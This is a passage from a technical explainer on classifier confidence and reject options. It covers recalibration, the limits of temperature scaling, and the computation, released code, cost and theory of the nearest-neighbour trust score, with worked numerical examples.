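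The measures can still disagree in that case, because they give different weight to errors at the top of the ranking. With 1,000 predictions, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to the area under the risk-coverage curve as an error in the middle, but only twice as much to AUGRC. The heavier penalty suits a system that will accept only its most confident predictions, but it gives a few errors too much influence if the system will accept 90% of its predictions. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets and found that AUGRC substantially changed the scores' rankings on five of them.

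### Where the gap comes from

Rabanser and Papernot list five causes of the gap and prove a bound that adds them together:

$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{noise}} + \varepsilon_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sample}} + \varepsilon_{\text{slack}}$$

The noise term is the error rate that even the Bayes-optimal classifier would have on the accepted inputs. The model term covers the additional errors of a classifier that is worse than the Bayes-optimal one, for instance because it is too simple. The ranking term is how much higher the average probability of correct classification would be if the accepted inputs were replaced by the best possible selection of the same size. The sampling term reflects the limited number of test examples and halves when that number quadruples. The last term covers distribution shift and training that stops short of the best fit.

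The published formula for the model term doesn't match its description. The formula gives zero for a classifier that answers "yes" to everything, however many of those answers are wrong, and the inequality can then fail. The inequality holds if the term is defined as the description implies.

Even then, the terms overlap. In the earlier example of 100 inputs, 50 have a 1% chance of error, 30 have a 10% chance and 20 have a 40% chance. Suppose all of this uncertainty is label noise. At 50% coverage, the best score accepts the 50 easy inputs. A worse score accepts 40 easy inputs and 10 hard ones, with 4.4 expected errors, or 8.8%. A perfect ordering would have no errors at this coverage, so the gap is 8.8 percentage points. The noise term is also 8.8 points, and the ranking term is 7.8 points. Their sum of 16.6 is nearly twice the actual gap, because the ten hard inputs raise both terms. The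 bound is therefore more useful for listing the causes of the gap than for measuring each one's share. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact, which makes it hard to assign the gap to individual causes.

Their experiments with Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, show how accuracy affects the excess area. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the version with 4 billion parameters answered 59.6% of questions correctly and had an excess area of 0.107. The version with 12 billion answered 74.5% correctly and had an excess of 0.082. A random score would have an excess of 0.308 at the smaller model's accuracy and 0.219 at the larger model's. The smaller model's excess was therefore 35% of the random score's, and the larger model's was 37%. The larger model had a smaller excess because it made fewer errors, and its confidence was no better at ranking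 them.

The smaller model's excess was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. A random score's excess is at most 0.368, whatever the accuracy, so on the noisiest questions the model's confidence was only slightly better than a random ranking.

### What recalibration can and can't change

Many recalibration methods pass a trained classifier's confidence through an increasing function, chosen so that the new values match the classifier's accuracy on labelled examples. Such a function could recover the correct probabilities for the second classifier of Bernhardt and colleagues. But it preserves the order of the scores, so the gap stays the same at every coverage.

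Recalibration can even make the ranking worse by creating ties. Histogram binning replaces every confidence in an interval with the accuracy observed there. If all values between 0.9 and 1 become 0.95, the system can no longer accept the more confident half of those predictions and reject the rest. Rabanser and Papernot cite 2024 experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues in which histogram binning consistently lowered the AUROC.

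Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, is a partial exception. It divides the raw numbers $z_j$ by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. With two classes this can't change the order, because confidence depends only on the difference between the two raw numbers. With three or more it can, as an example from Rabanser and Papernot shows:

| Raw numbers | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=3$ |
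|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first input has two runners-up at a moderate distance, and the second has one very close and one far behind. A higher temperature gives moderately distant classes a much larger share of the probability. The very close class already had nearly as much probability as the winner, so it has little left to gain.

Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are extremely rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This isn't a very convincing argument, since the two inputs in the table swap places at every temperature above about 1.7. Better evidence comes from their measurements on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Rabanser and Papernot obtained these results with a small convolutional network, a standard type of network for images:

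| Confidence score | ECE | Excess area |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.142 | 0.086 |
| Softmax confidence after temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| Average of five networks | 0.019 | 0.065 |

Temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but only about 1% of the excess area. Averaging five networks reduced the excess area by 24%, although the average was slightly less well calibrated than the temperature-scaled single network.

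Averaging the predictions of several networks can separate inputs that a single network scores alike. Suppose one network gives "fox" a probability of 0.9 on two photographs and is wrong about the second. Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, might agree with it on the first photograph and disagree on the second. The average probability of "fox" would then stay near 0.9 on the first and fall on the second. No function of the first network's confidence could separate the two photographs, because that confidence is 0.9 for both.

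Some of the 24% reduction may come from better accuracy, since averaging also corrects some predictions and the excess area tends to fall with the error rate. A second experiment by Rabanser and Papernot gives more direct evidence about ranking. They trained a small additional network to predict a classifier's errors from its features, the numbers it uses to represent an input internally. On CIFAR-100, as the classifier's training went on, this network gained a large advantage over softmax confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but almost none over the average of several networks. A single network's features therefore contained information about its errors that its softmax confidence didn't reflect.

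Better calibration can sometimes improve a ranking. Suppose the classifier with a constant confidence of 0.9 is right on 70% of blurred photographs and 95% of sharp ones, and a fifth of the photographs are blurred. It is calibrated overall but miscalibrated on each group. Changing its confidence to 0.7 on blurred photographs and 0.95 on sharp ones calibrates it on both groups and ranks the blurred photographs, where errors are more common, below the sharp ones. A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated on many such groups at once. Gollakota and colleagues proved in 2025 that an additional model can predict a classifier's errors better than the classifier's own confidence does only if the classifier is not multicalibrated.

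### A detector that was calibrated only on average

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of good overall calibration hiding large differences between tasks. Jev is a commercial model trained to answer questions with calibrated probabilities. The researchers used it to detect ten kinds of failure in language models' behaviour, such as complying with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. They asked Jev whether a given response showed the failure, without giving it any labelled examples.

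Jev's ECE was 0.047 across 31 pooled benchmarks, but its median ECE on individual benchmarks was 0.168. Because the samples were small, even a perfectly calibrated score would have had an ECE of about 0.074 on a single benchmark. Jev's probabilities were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, and these errors partly cancelled out when the benchmarks were pooled.

For a yes-or-no question, Jev's confidence is the distance between its probability and 0.5. This confidence had an error AUROC of 0.780 over all items. It ranked errors well on jailbreaks (0.846) but worse than chance on social bias (0.355). The most confident tenth of Jev's answers about social bias were all wrong, so a reject option that kept only those answers would have kept only errors.

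The social-bias benchmarks contain pairs of texts that a language model wrote about people of different genders or races. A pair counts as a failure if the two texts differ in a way that fits a stereotype. Nearly 90% of the pairs were labelled as failures, but the average probability of failure that Jev gave was 0.35. Jev therefore answered "no" to many pairs labelled as failures, and the lower the probability it gave, the more confident its wrong answer was. Guo and colleagues attribute the poor result to their general question, which didn't describe what the labels recorded. The design of the benchmarks also contributed. One of them required the language model to make clear which person was more competent, which made a difference between the two people almost inevitable.

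Recalibration could change the ranking of errors here, even with an increasing function. If it raises Jev's probability of a failure from 0.4 to 0.8, the answer changes from "no" to "yes" and the confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The earlier argument applies only when the function acts on the confidence in a fixed prediction.

Guo and colleagues tried something similar, using labelled examples to move the cut-off between "no" and "yes". They measured the result by F1 score, which combines the share of failures that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the two social-bias benchmarks with enough examples of both labels, F1 rose from 0.13 to 0.82 on one and from 0.32 to 0.88 on the other, but answering "yes" to every pair would have scored 0.82 and 0.91.

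## How the trust score is computed

Unlike recalibration, the trust score adds new information about each input, which it gets from labelled examples, usually the training data. Calculating it requires those examples, a way to measure the distance between two inputs, and the class the classifier predicted, but not the classifier's probabilities.

Jiang and colleagues split the calculation into two algorithms. The first runs once, in advance, and removes isolated examples from each class. The second runs for every prediction and compares two distances.

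### Removing isolated examples

The first algorithm handles each class separately. For each example $x$, it finds $r_k(x)$, the radius of the smallest ball around $x$ that contains at least $k$ examples of the class. $x$ itself counts as one of the $k$, so with $k = 2$ the radius is the distance to the nearest other example of the same class. A small radius means $x$ lies in a crowded part of its class.

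The algorithm then looks for a cut-off radius $\varepsilon$ that at most a share $\alpha$ of the class exceeds. If the class has $n$ examples,

$$\varepsilon = \inf\{\, r > 0 : |\{x : r_k(x) > r\}| \le \alpha n \,\}$$

The examples with a radius of at most $\varepsilon$ form the high-density set of the class, and the algorithm drops the rest.

Suppose class A has examples at (1,0), (2,0) and (2,1), and class B has examples at (0,3), (0,4), (1,4) and a stray point, perhaps a labelling mistake, at (0,0.5). Let $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.25$. Each example's radius is then its distance to the nearest other example in its class. In class B, the radius is 2.5 for the stray point and 1 for the other three. The algorithm may drop one example in four, so $\varepsilon$ is 1 and it drops the stray point. In class A, $\alpha n$ is 0.75, which is less than one example, so the algorithm keeps all three.

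Each class has its own cut-off, so a class whose examples are naturally spread out doesn't lose a larger share than a compact one.

The filter only detects whether an example is isolated, so it can miss errors. If a second stray B example lay at (0,0.6), each stray would have a neighbour 0.1 away and the filter would keep both. A larger $k$ helps. With $k = 10$, the filter keeps strays only if they come in groups of at least ten. It can also drop good examples that are unusual, such as the few sevens with a bar through the stem in a set of digits.

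### Dividing one distance by the other

The second algorithm measures how far the new input is from each class, meaning the distance to the nearest example in that class's high-density set. Write $H_\ell$ for the high-density set of class $\ell$, $h(x)$ for the predicted class and $\tilde h(x)$ for the nearest class other than the predicted one. The trust score is

$$\xi(h,x) = \frac{d(x, H_{\tilde h(x)})}{d(x, H_{h(x)})}$$

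In the example, suppose the classifier predicts A for a new input at (0,0). The nearest A example is (1,0), at a distance of 1. Without the filter, the nearest B example is the stray point, at a distance of 0.5, so the score is 0.5/1 = 0.5. With the filter, the nearest B example is (0,3), at a distance of 3, so the score is 3/1 = 3.

| Examples used | Distance to A | Distance to B | Score if the prediction is A | Score if the prediction is B |
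|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| High-density sets | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1/3 |

A score of 1 means the input is equally far from the predicted class and the nearest other class. Scores above 1 support the prediction, and scores below 1 count against it. In this example, the stray point reversed the result, making the prediction of A look doubtful and a prediction of B look sound.

With more than two classes, only the predicted class and the nearest other class affect the score. An input close to one other class gets the same score as an input equally close to five others, although the second may well be more ambiguous.

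### Inputs that match a training example

If a new input coincides with an example of the predicted class, the denominator is zero and the formula has no finite value. If it coincides with an example of another class, the score is 0. If it coincides with examples of both, the formula gives 0/0.

The code that Google (2018) released for the trust score adds $10^{-12}$ to the denominator to avoid division by zero. An input that exactly matches a training example of the predicted class then gets an enormous score, such as $3 \times 10^{12}$ when the nearest other class is 3 away, and ranks at the top. If it also exactly matches an example of another class, its score is 0 and it ranks at the bottom. A wrong prediction can rank at the top if the matching example has a wrong label that survived the filter and the classifier has learned to predict that label.

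The released code also differs from the published formula by measuring the distance to the second-nearest example in each class instead of the nearest. In the worked example with a prediction of A, this gives 3/2 = 1.5 without the filter and 4/2 = 2 with it, where the formula gives 0.5 and 3. With this change, a single stray point can't determine the distance to its class, and a single exact match doesn't make the denominator zero. Comparing published trust scores requires knowing which version produced them.

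Alibi, a software library from Seldon, lets the user choose how to measure the distance to each class. According to Seldon's *Source code for alibi.confidence.trustscore*, it uses the distance to the second-nearest example by default, but it can use any other neighbour or the average distance to several. Its filter doesn't count an example as its own neighbour, so $k = 10$ means the tenth-nearest other example in Alibi but the ninth-nearest in Google's code.

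Under the published formula, every example in the high-density sets that the classifier gets right has a distance of zero to its own class, because it matches itself exactly. New inputs rarely match an example exactly, so scores on those examples are almost useless for predicting scores on new inputs. An engineer therefore has to test the trust score, and choose its threshold, on separate labelled data. Jiang and colleagues did this on their smaller datasets by building the score from half of the data and evaluating it on the other half.

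### How much to filter

Jiang and colleagues fixed $k$ at 10 throughout and chose $\alpha$ by cross-validation, repeatedly setting aside part of the training data and testing each candidate value on it. The candidates were negative powers of 2, such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. For each candidate, they examined the predictions with the lowest trust scores, taking a share equal to the classifier's error rate. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, this was the lowest-scoring 10%. They chose the $\alpha$ for which the largest share of these predictions were wrong.

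They found that the results weren't very sensitive to $k$ or $\alpha$. This may be because a stray point affects only the inputs that are closer to it than to the rest of its class. In a large dataset, those may be a small fraction of all inputs, even though one stray point changed the score in the worked example from 3 to 0.5.

The filter was skipped on four larger image datasets (MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) to save time. Without it, $k$ and $\alpha$ have no role, and the published method's only remaining setting is the distance measure. Choosing another $\alpha$ by cross-validation didn't improve the results on these datasets.

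The filter can't always be used. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) calculates trust scores on a version of ImageNet in which the rarest classes have only five images. With $k = 10$, those images have no tenth neighbour in their own class. Kaur and colleagues left the filter out on all their datasets for efficiency.

The released code includes another filter, which Jiang and colleagues mention but didn't test. It is meant to remove examples whose neighbours, drawn from all classes, have conflicting labels. Google's version computes the cut-off from every class's share of each example's neighbours, including the many shares that are zero. As a result, with two classes and $\alpha$ up to 1/2, the filter never removes anything.

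Seldon's version compares only the largest class share among each example's neighbours, so it does remove examples, but not necessarily the mislabelled ones. An example whose ten neighbours (itself included) are split evenly between two classes has a largest share of 0.5 and is among the first removed. A mislabelled example surrounded by nine examples of another class has a largest share of 0.9 and will probably stay. This filter therefore mostly removes examples where classes overlap, while the filter in the 2018 paper removes those at the sparse edges of each class.

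### Where to measure distance

The formula works with any list of numbers that represents an input. Jiang and colleagues suggest using the raw input, the classifier's internal features, or a representation that another model learned without labels.

For a table of a few measurements, the obvious choice is to compute the score on the raw inputs, but the result then depends on their units. Seldon's *TrustScores*, the documentation for the Alibi version, warns that nearest-neighbour methods may be unsuitable when features have very different scales. Suppose both coordinates in the worked example are in centimetres, and the first is converted to millimetres. The example at (1,4) becomes (10,4), which makes it the most isolated member of class B, so the filter drops it and keeps the stray point. The nearest A example is now 10 away instead of 1. The trust score falls from 3 to 0.5/10 = 0.05, although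 only the units have changed. Rescaling every feature to a similar spread avoids this problem, but it treats every feature as equally important, which may be wrong.

For images, distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to similarity. Most people wouldn't notice if a digit moved a few pixels to the left, but many pixel values would change completely. Researchers therefore usually measure distances between internal features. In their 2018 paper, Jiang and colleagues tried the raw numbers that go into softmax and the layer before them, which holds 128 numbers per image in their MNIST network and 512 in the others. Bernhardt and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues also used the layer just before the output. Jiang and colleagues report in one place that later layers generally work better, but in another that the choice of layer made little difference on the image datasets.

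Using internal features requires access to the classifier's internals, which someone who rents a model over the internet may not have. It also makes the trust score less independent of the classifier it is supposed to check. If a network mistakes a certain kind of four for a nine because it represents them in nearly the same way, the nearest examples in its feature space will be nines too.

A separate model can avoid both drawbacks. Seldon's *Trust Scores applied to MNIST* trains an auto-encoder, a network that learns to compress an image and then reconstruct it. The auto-encoder turns the 784 pixels of each digit into 64 numbers, and the trust score uses the distances between these 64-number encodings. The classifier is very simple and works directly on the pixels, and the trust score takes only predictions from it.

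### Time and memory

Filtering requires a one-time search for neighbours within each class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so comparing every pair within a class takes about 12.5 million distance calculations, or 125 million for all ten classes.

For every new input, the method then searches for the nearest training example in each class. The simplest search compares the input with all 50,000 training images. With 512 features per image, each prediction requires 25.6 million squared differences, and the stored features take up about 100 megabytes. Jiang and colleagues reduced the features to 20 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps only the coordinates along the directions in which the data vary most. With 20 dimensions, the search requires 1 million squared differences and the features take up 4 megabytes. They report similar performance after the reduction.

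Google's and Seldon's versions speed up the search by storing each class's examples in a k-d tree, a structure that divides the space into nested boxes. The program can then skip any box that is too far away to contain the nearest example. This saves a lot of work when the data has only a few dimensions, but much less when it has hundreds, because few boxes are then clearly too far away.

Researchers have disagreed about how serious a problem the nearest-neighbour search is for large datasets. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) calls the lack of scalability a clear drawback of the trust score, because searching a large dataset is "extremely costly in both computation and memory". *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (2017), which proposed an earlier score based on nearest neighbours, estimates that with known shortcuts, a search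 through a million images with a thousand features each would need at most 5 million operations per input. Comparing the input with every image would take about a billion multiplications.

Later work supports the view that the search is fast enough to be practical. Kaur and colleagues ran it on ImageNet with FAISS, a library from Meta that uses graphics processors. Their network, ResNet-50, represents each image with 2,048 features, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so an exhaustive search takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, compared with about 4 billion to run the network itself. Memory is a bigger burden, because the features fill about 10 gigabytes at ordinary precision, roughly a hundred times as much as the network. Whoever uses the classifier also has to keep the training data or features derived from them, which could be a problem if the examples are medical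 records.

### How to read the score

A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the class of the training example closest to the input. The trust score is above 1 when a nearest-neighbour classifier using the filtered examples would give the same class as the actual prediction, and below 1 when it would give a different class. In the worked example, the nearest-neighbour classifier would predict A after filtering, so a prediction of A scores 3 and a prediction of B scores 1/3.

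The trust score measures how strongly a nearest-neighbour classifier agrees or disagrees with a prediction, so it can rank two predictions that the nearest-neighbour classifier would both confirm. It doesn't change the original prediction. Replacing every prediction that scores below 1 with the nearest class would turn the system into a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is often less accurate than the classifier being checked.

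For comparison, Google's code includes a simpler score, which is the share of the ten nearest examples that belong to the predicted class. This share can take only eleven values, so many predictions get the same score.

The 2018 paper also compares the trust score with the 1-nn ratio, which is computed from the distances to the closest and second-closest classes and ignores the classifier's prediction. If we divide the larger distance by the smaller, the ratio in the filtered example is 3. The trust score equals this ratio when the classifier predicts the closest class, and its inverse, 1/3, when the classifier predicts the second-closest. A high 1-nn ratio can therefore show that an input clearly belongs to one class even though the classifier predicts the other. Comparing the two scores in tests helps to show how much of the trust score's usefulness comes from checking the prediction.

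A trust score is a ratio that can be any number from zero upwards, not a probability. A score of 3 doesn't mean that the odds are three to one that the prediction is correct. In the published NIPS 2018 reviews of the paper, one reviewer pointed out that a score at the 90th percentile doesn't imply 90% accuracy either. The reviewer doubted that users could tell from the score whether to rely on a prediction, and advised against calling it "trust". This objection applies to showing people the raw score, but matters less for a reject option, which uses only the order of the scores.

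*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) uses the distances to get a probability statement. It inverts the ratio and omits the filter, dividing the distance to the nearest example with the same label by the distance to the nearest with a different one. The method assumes a label for the new input, adds it to the examples and calculates the ratio for all of them. The label's p-value is the share of examples, counting the new input itself, with a ratio at least as high as the new input's. In the worked example, if we assume label A, the new input has a ratio of 2, the stray point has 5 and the other six examples are all below 1, so the p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. If the examples and the new input arrive in random order, the true label gets a p-value this low at most 25% of the time. The p-value measures how unusual the label would be, not the chance that the prediction is correct.

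The trust score works with any classifier. Jiang and colleagues applied it to neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, and proved that under certain conditions very high and very low scores indicate whether the prediction matches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier. But they didn't provide a method for setting the threshold. A threshold of 1 rejects every prediction that differs from the nearest-neighbour classifier's, which might be 2% of inputs on one dataset and 30% on another, regardless of how harmful an error is or how much work a review takes.

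## What the theory of the trust score guarantees

Jiang and colleagues prove four theorems. The first three show that, as the number of examples grows, the ones the filter keeps come to match the region where the class is truly dense. The fourth shows when a very low or very high trust score indicates whether the classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier.

### Measuring the filter's error

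Suppose the examples of a class come from a distribution with density $f$, which is high where such inputs are common. The true high-density set is the region where $f$ is at least some cut-off $\lambda_\alpha$, chosen so that the region holds a share $1-\alpha$ of the class:

$$H_\alpha = \{x : f(x) \ge \lambda_\alpha\}$$

The filter has only a finite sample to work with, and it returns a list of examples, $\hat H_\alpha$. The theorems compare this list with the true region by their Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other set:

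$$d_H(A,B) = \max\Big\{\sup_{a \in A} d(a,B),\ \sup_{b \in B} d(b,A)\Big\}$$

Let the true region be the interval from 0 to 1, and let the filter keep examples at 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The points in the interval farthest from any kept example are 0.45 and 0.75, which are each 0.15 away, so the Hausdorff distance is 0.15. If the filter also keeps a stray example at 1.5, the Hausdorff distance rises to 0.5. A small Hausdorff distance therefore rules out large gaps and distant strays. It also limits the error in the trust score's two distances, because an input's distance to the kept examples differs from its distance to the true region by at most $d_H$.

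### Theorems 1 to 3: how fast the error shrinks

Theorem 1 covers $n$ examples with $D$ features each. If $k$ lies in a certain range, then with high probability

$$d_H(H_\alpha, \hat H_\alpha) \le C\left(n^{-1/(2D)} + \left(\frac{\log n}{k}\right)^{1/(2\beta)}\right)$$

The constant $C$ depends on the distribution, and $\beta$ describes how the density changes at the edge of the region. With $\beta = 1$, the density changes in proportion to the distance from the edge.

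The first term comes from choosing the cut-off. In a random sample, the share of examples inside the region typically differs from the true share by about $1/\sqrt n$, so the filter removes slightly too much or too little. The proof covers the worst case, in which misplacing a share $s$ of the probability moves the edge by about $s^{1/D}$, the side of a $D$-dimensional cube of volume $s$. Setting $s = 1/\sqrt n$ gives $n^{-1/(2D)}$.

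| Examples | $n^{-1/(2D)}$ for $D = 2$ | $n^{-1/(2D)}$ for $D = 50$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.87 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.83 |

The bound multiplies these numbers by an unknown $C$, so they aren't distances, but they show how much the term shrinks with more data. Halving it takes 16 times as many examples in two dimensions and $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times as many in fifty.

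A better filter wouldn't help much. According to *Adaptive Hausdorff estimation of density level sets* (2009), the best possible worst-case error rate, ignoring logarithmic factors, is $n^{-1/(D+2\beta)}$. At that rate, with $D = 50$ and $\beta = 1$, halving the error still takes $2^{52}$ times as many examples.

The second term shrinks only if $k$ grows faster than $\log n$. For $D = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the theorem allows $k$ to be about $\sqrt n$. With 10,000 examples, $k$ is then about 100 and the second term is 0.30. Jiang and colleagues used $k = 10$ in all their experiments, which makes the term 0.96 for the same number of examples, and adding more data makes it slightly larger.

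When the data lie on a $d$-dimensional surface, or manifold, Theorem 2 replaces $D$ with the smaller number $d$. For example, photographs of one object, taken from every direction at a fixed distance, may have thousands of pixels, but two angles determine each photograph. Here $d$ is 2, so the first term is $n^{-1/4}$ however many pixels there are. The filter stays the same and doesn't require $d$ as an input, because it uses only distances between examples.

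Theorem 3 adds noise. A share $1-\eta$ of the examples lie on the surface and the other $\eta$ are scattered through the full space. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\eta$, the rate still depends only on $d$, and the filter recovers the high-density set for the part of the class on the surface, with $\alpha$ replaced by

$$\tilde\alpha = \frac{\alpha - \eta}{1 - \eta}$$

If 4% of the examples are noise and the filter removes 10%, it removes the noise and another 6%, which is 6.25% of the examples on the surface.

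The theorem requires most examples to lie exactly on the surface, although Jiang and colleagues present its setting as the realistic case, where data only lie near one. If a camera adds a little noise to every photograph, none of the photographs lie exactly on the surface, and the theorem doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to the paper's own tests on large image datasets, because they left out the filter. That made $\alpha$ 0, so it couldn't be larger than $\eta$, as the theorem requires.

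### Theorem 4: from distances to classes

The fourth theorem needs enough data, classes that each satisfy the conditions of Theorem 3, and a margin assumption. Write $M_i$ for the true dense region of class $i$. For some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, every input $x$ and every pair of classes must satisfy

$$\frac{d(x, M_i)}{d(x, M_j)} < 1 - \gamma \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(i \mid x) > P(j \mid x)$$

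When $\gamma = 0.2$, a digit must be more likely to be a seven than a one if its distance to the dense region of the sevens is less than 80% of its distance to the dense region of the ones.

Let $a$ be the true distance from the input to the dense region of the predicted class, $b$ the distance to that of the nearest other class, and $\epsilon_n$ the largest Hausdorff error for any class. Let $h^*$ be the Bayes-optimal classifier. Then, with high probability, the trust score $\xi$ satisfies

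$$\xi < 1 - \gamma - \frac{\epsilon_n}{a + \epsilon_n}\left(\frac{b}{a} + 1\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad h(x) \ne h^*(x)$$

$$\frac{1}{\xi} < 1 - \gamma - \frac{\epsilon_n}{b + \epsilon_n}\left(\frac{a}{b} + 1\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad h(x) = h^*(x)$$

The first line holds because each measured distance is off by at most $\epsilon_n$. The score is therefore at least $(b - \epsilon_n)/(a + \epsilon_n)$, which equals $b/a$ minus the correction in the formula. If the score is below the limit, $b/a$ must be below $1 - \gamma$. By the margin assumption, the other class is then more probable than the predicted one, so the optimal classifier wouldn't have made this prediction. The second line follows in the same way, with the two distances exchanged.

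With unlimited data the corrections vanish. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, a score below 0.8 means disagreement, a score above 1.25 means agreement, and anything in between is inconclusive. With limited data the limits are stricter. If $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $\epsilon_n = 0.1$, the lower limit is 0.73. The measured score can't be above 1.1/1.9, or 0.58, so it will be low enough to show the disagreement. If $\epsilon_n$ is 0.5, the limit falls to 0.5 and the score could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, so it may not be low enough to show the disagreement.

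The guarantee holds for all inputs and all classifiers at once, including a network trained on the same examples, because chance determines only whether the filtered examples represent the dense regions well. But users of the score don't know $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ or $\epsilon_n$, so they can't determine from the theorem whether a score of 3 is high enough.

### Do the premises hold?

The conditions on the data are stricter than they look. They require a continuous density, which a table with yes-or-no columns doesn't have. Theorem 4 also assumes surfaces without edges, like a sphere, but many kinds of variation have limits. For example, a handwritten seven can slant only so far before it stops being a seven. These assumptions may be harmless simplifications, but the theorem doesn't cover data that depart from them even slightly.

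Every class needs enough data, including the rarest. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, removed 95% of the training images from five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, leaving 250 in each. On the five full classes, the trust score predicted the network's performance about as well as the other scores they tried. On the depleted classes, neither the trust score nor softmax confidence predicted it accurately. Sparse sampling may explain part of this for the trust score. On a two-dimensional surface, with a twentieth as many examples, the nearest one is about 4.5 times as far away. The greater distance lowers the trust score when the network correctly predicts a rare class, and raises it when the network mistakes a rare class for a common one.

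The margin assumption is more demanding because it links distance to the right answer. If we knew the true dense regions, Theorem 4 would only restate this assumption. Jiang and colleagues prove that regions estimated from a sample can be used in place of the true ones.

The assumption can fail when one class is much larger than another. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are ill, and their blood measurements are spread evenly between 10 and 11. Of the 9,900 healthy patients, 90% are spread evenly between 0 and 9 and the other 10% between 9 and 14. There are then 198 healthy patients between 10 and 11, so a new patient at 10.5 is healthy with a probability of 66%. With $\alpha = 1/8$, the filter removes nearly all the healthy patients above 9, because they are the most isolated in their class. This leaves the new patient in the middle of the ill patients and 1.5 away from the nearest healthy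 one. A prediction of "ill" gets a score well over 100, while "healthy", the Bayes-optimal answer, gets a score close to 0. The assumption fails here for every choice of $\gamma$, because the distance to the ill region is zero. This happens because the filter defines each dense region within its own class and ignores how large the classes are.

The assumption also depends on how one measures distance. In the earlier example, changing one coordinate from centimetres to millimetres lowered a trust score from 3 to 0.05, although the class probabilities stayed the same. If the trust score uses distances between a network's internal features, the theorem's Bayes-optimal classifier is the best one that uses only those features, so it can't distinguish a four from a nine if the network represents them identically.

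Where the classes' dense regions overlap, both true distances are zero and the theorem gives no conclusion. The score then depends on which class has the closest example. If the classes split 60 to 40, the nearest example belongs to the less likely class about 40% of the time, and a prediction of the more likely class then scores below 1.

A vote among many neighbours avoids this problem. *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2014) proves, without any margin assumption about distances, that such a vote usually matches the Bayes-optimal classifier except near the boundary between classes. But the paper's bound can require many neighbours, at least 369 for a 60 to 40 split and a 5% failure probability, whereas the trust score uses one from each class.

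### Agreement is not correctness

Even when every premise holds, a prediction that agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier can be wrong. Where the classes split 60 to 40, such a prediction is wrong 40% of the time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the score can predict misclassification, only that it can "predict when the classifier is making an unreasonable decision".

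The probability of an error has two parts:

$$1 - P(h(x) \mid x) = \big[1 - P(h^*(x) \mid x)\big] + \big[P(h^*(x) \mid x) - P(h(x) \mid x)\big]$$

The first part is the error that even the best classifier would make on this input, and the second is the extra error from choosing a less likely class. Theorem 4 shows when the second part is zero, but it gives no useful bound on the first part.

This makes the theorem more useful for rejecting predictions than for accepting them. If another class is more probable than the predicted one, the prediction has less than a 50% chance of being correct. Under Chow's rule, the system then rejects it whenever a rejection is less than half as bad as an error. With two classes, a high score guarantees only that the chance of an error is at most 50%. If a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, the system should reject a prediction when the class probabilities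 are 60% and 40% and accept one when they are 99% and 1%, but both predictions may have scores in the range that guarantees agreement.

The difference between agreement and correctness matters less when the classes hardly overlap. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) cites a network that misclassifies only 0.05% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs when separating animals from everything else. The unavoidable error on that task must be tiny, so agreement is nearly the same as correctness there. In diagnosis from a few measurements, most of the error could be unavoidable.

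### The dispute over the word "trust"

In their published reviews, the reviewers of Jiang and colleagues' paper disagreed somewhat about its merits. One praised the theory and thought the analysis was correct, while another admitted to not having followed all the proofs. A third called the guarantees the paper's main strength but objected to the name "trust score". This reviewer argued that trust is a person's attitude towards something they rely on in an uncertain situation, and that the score takes no account of any person.

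*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) makes the same distinction between trust, a user's attitude, and trustworthiness, the property of a system that justifies that trust. People can trust an untrustworthy system or distrust a trustworthy one. By these definitions, the trust score is at best a narrow measure of trustworthiness.

The same reviewer pointed out that a score at the 90th percentile doesn't mean 90% accuracy. A percentile only shows how a prediction ranks against others. If a classifier is right 60% of the time and the score is random, predictions at the 90th percentile are also right 60% of the time. With a very accurate classifier, predictions at the 10th percentile might be right 98% of the time. This is a problem for one use Jiang and colleagues propose, showing scores directly to users. After reading their reply, the reviewer still thought they hadn't explained what the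 ranking was for.

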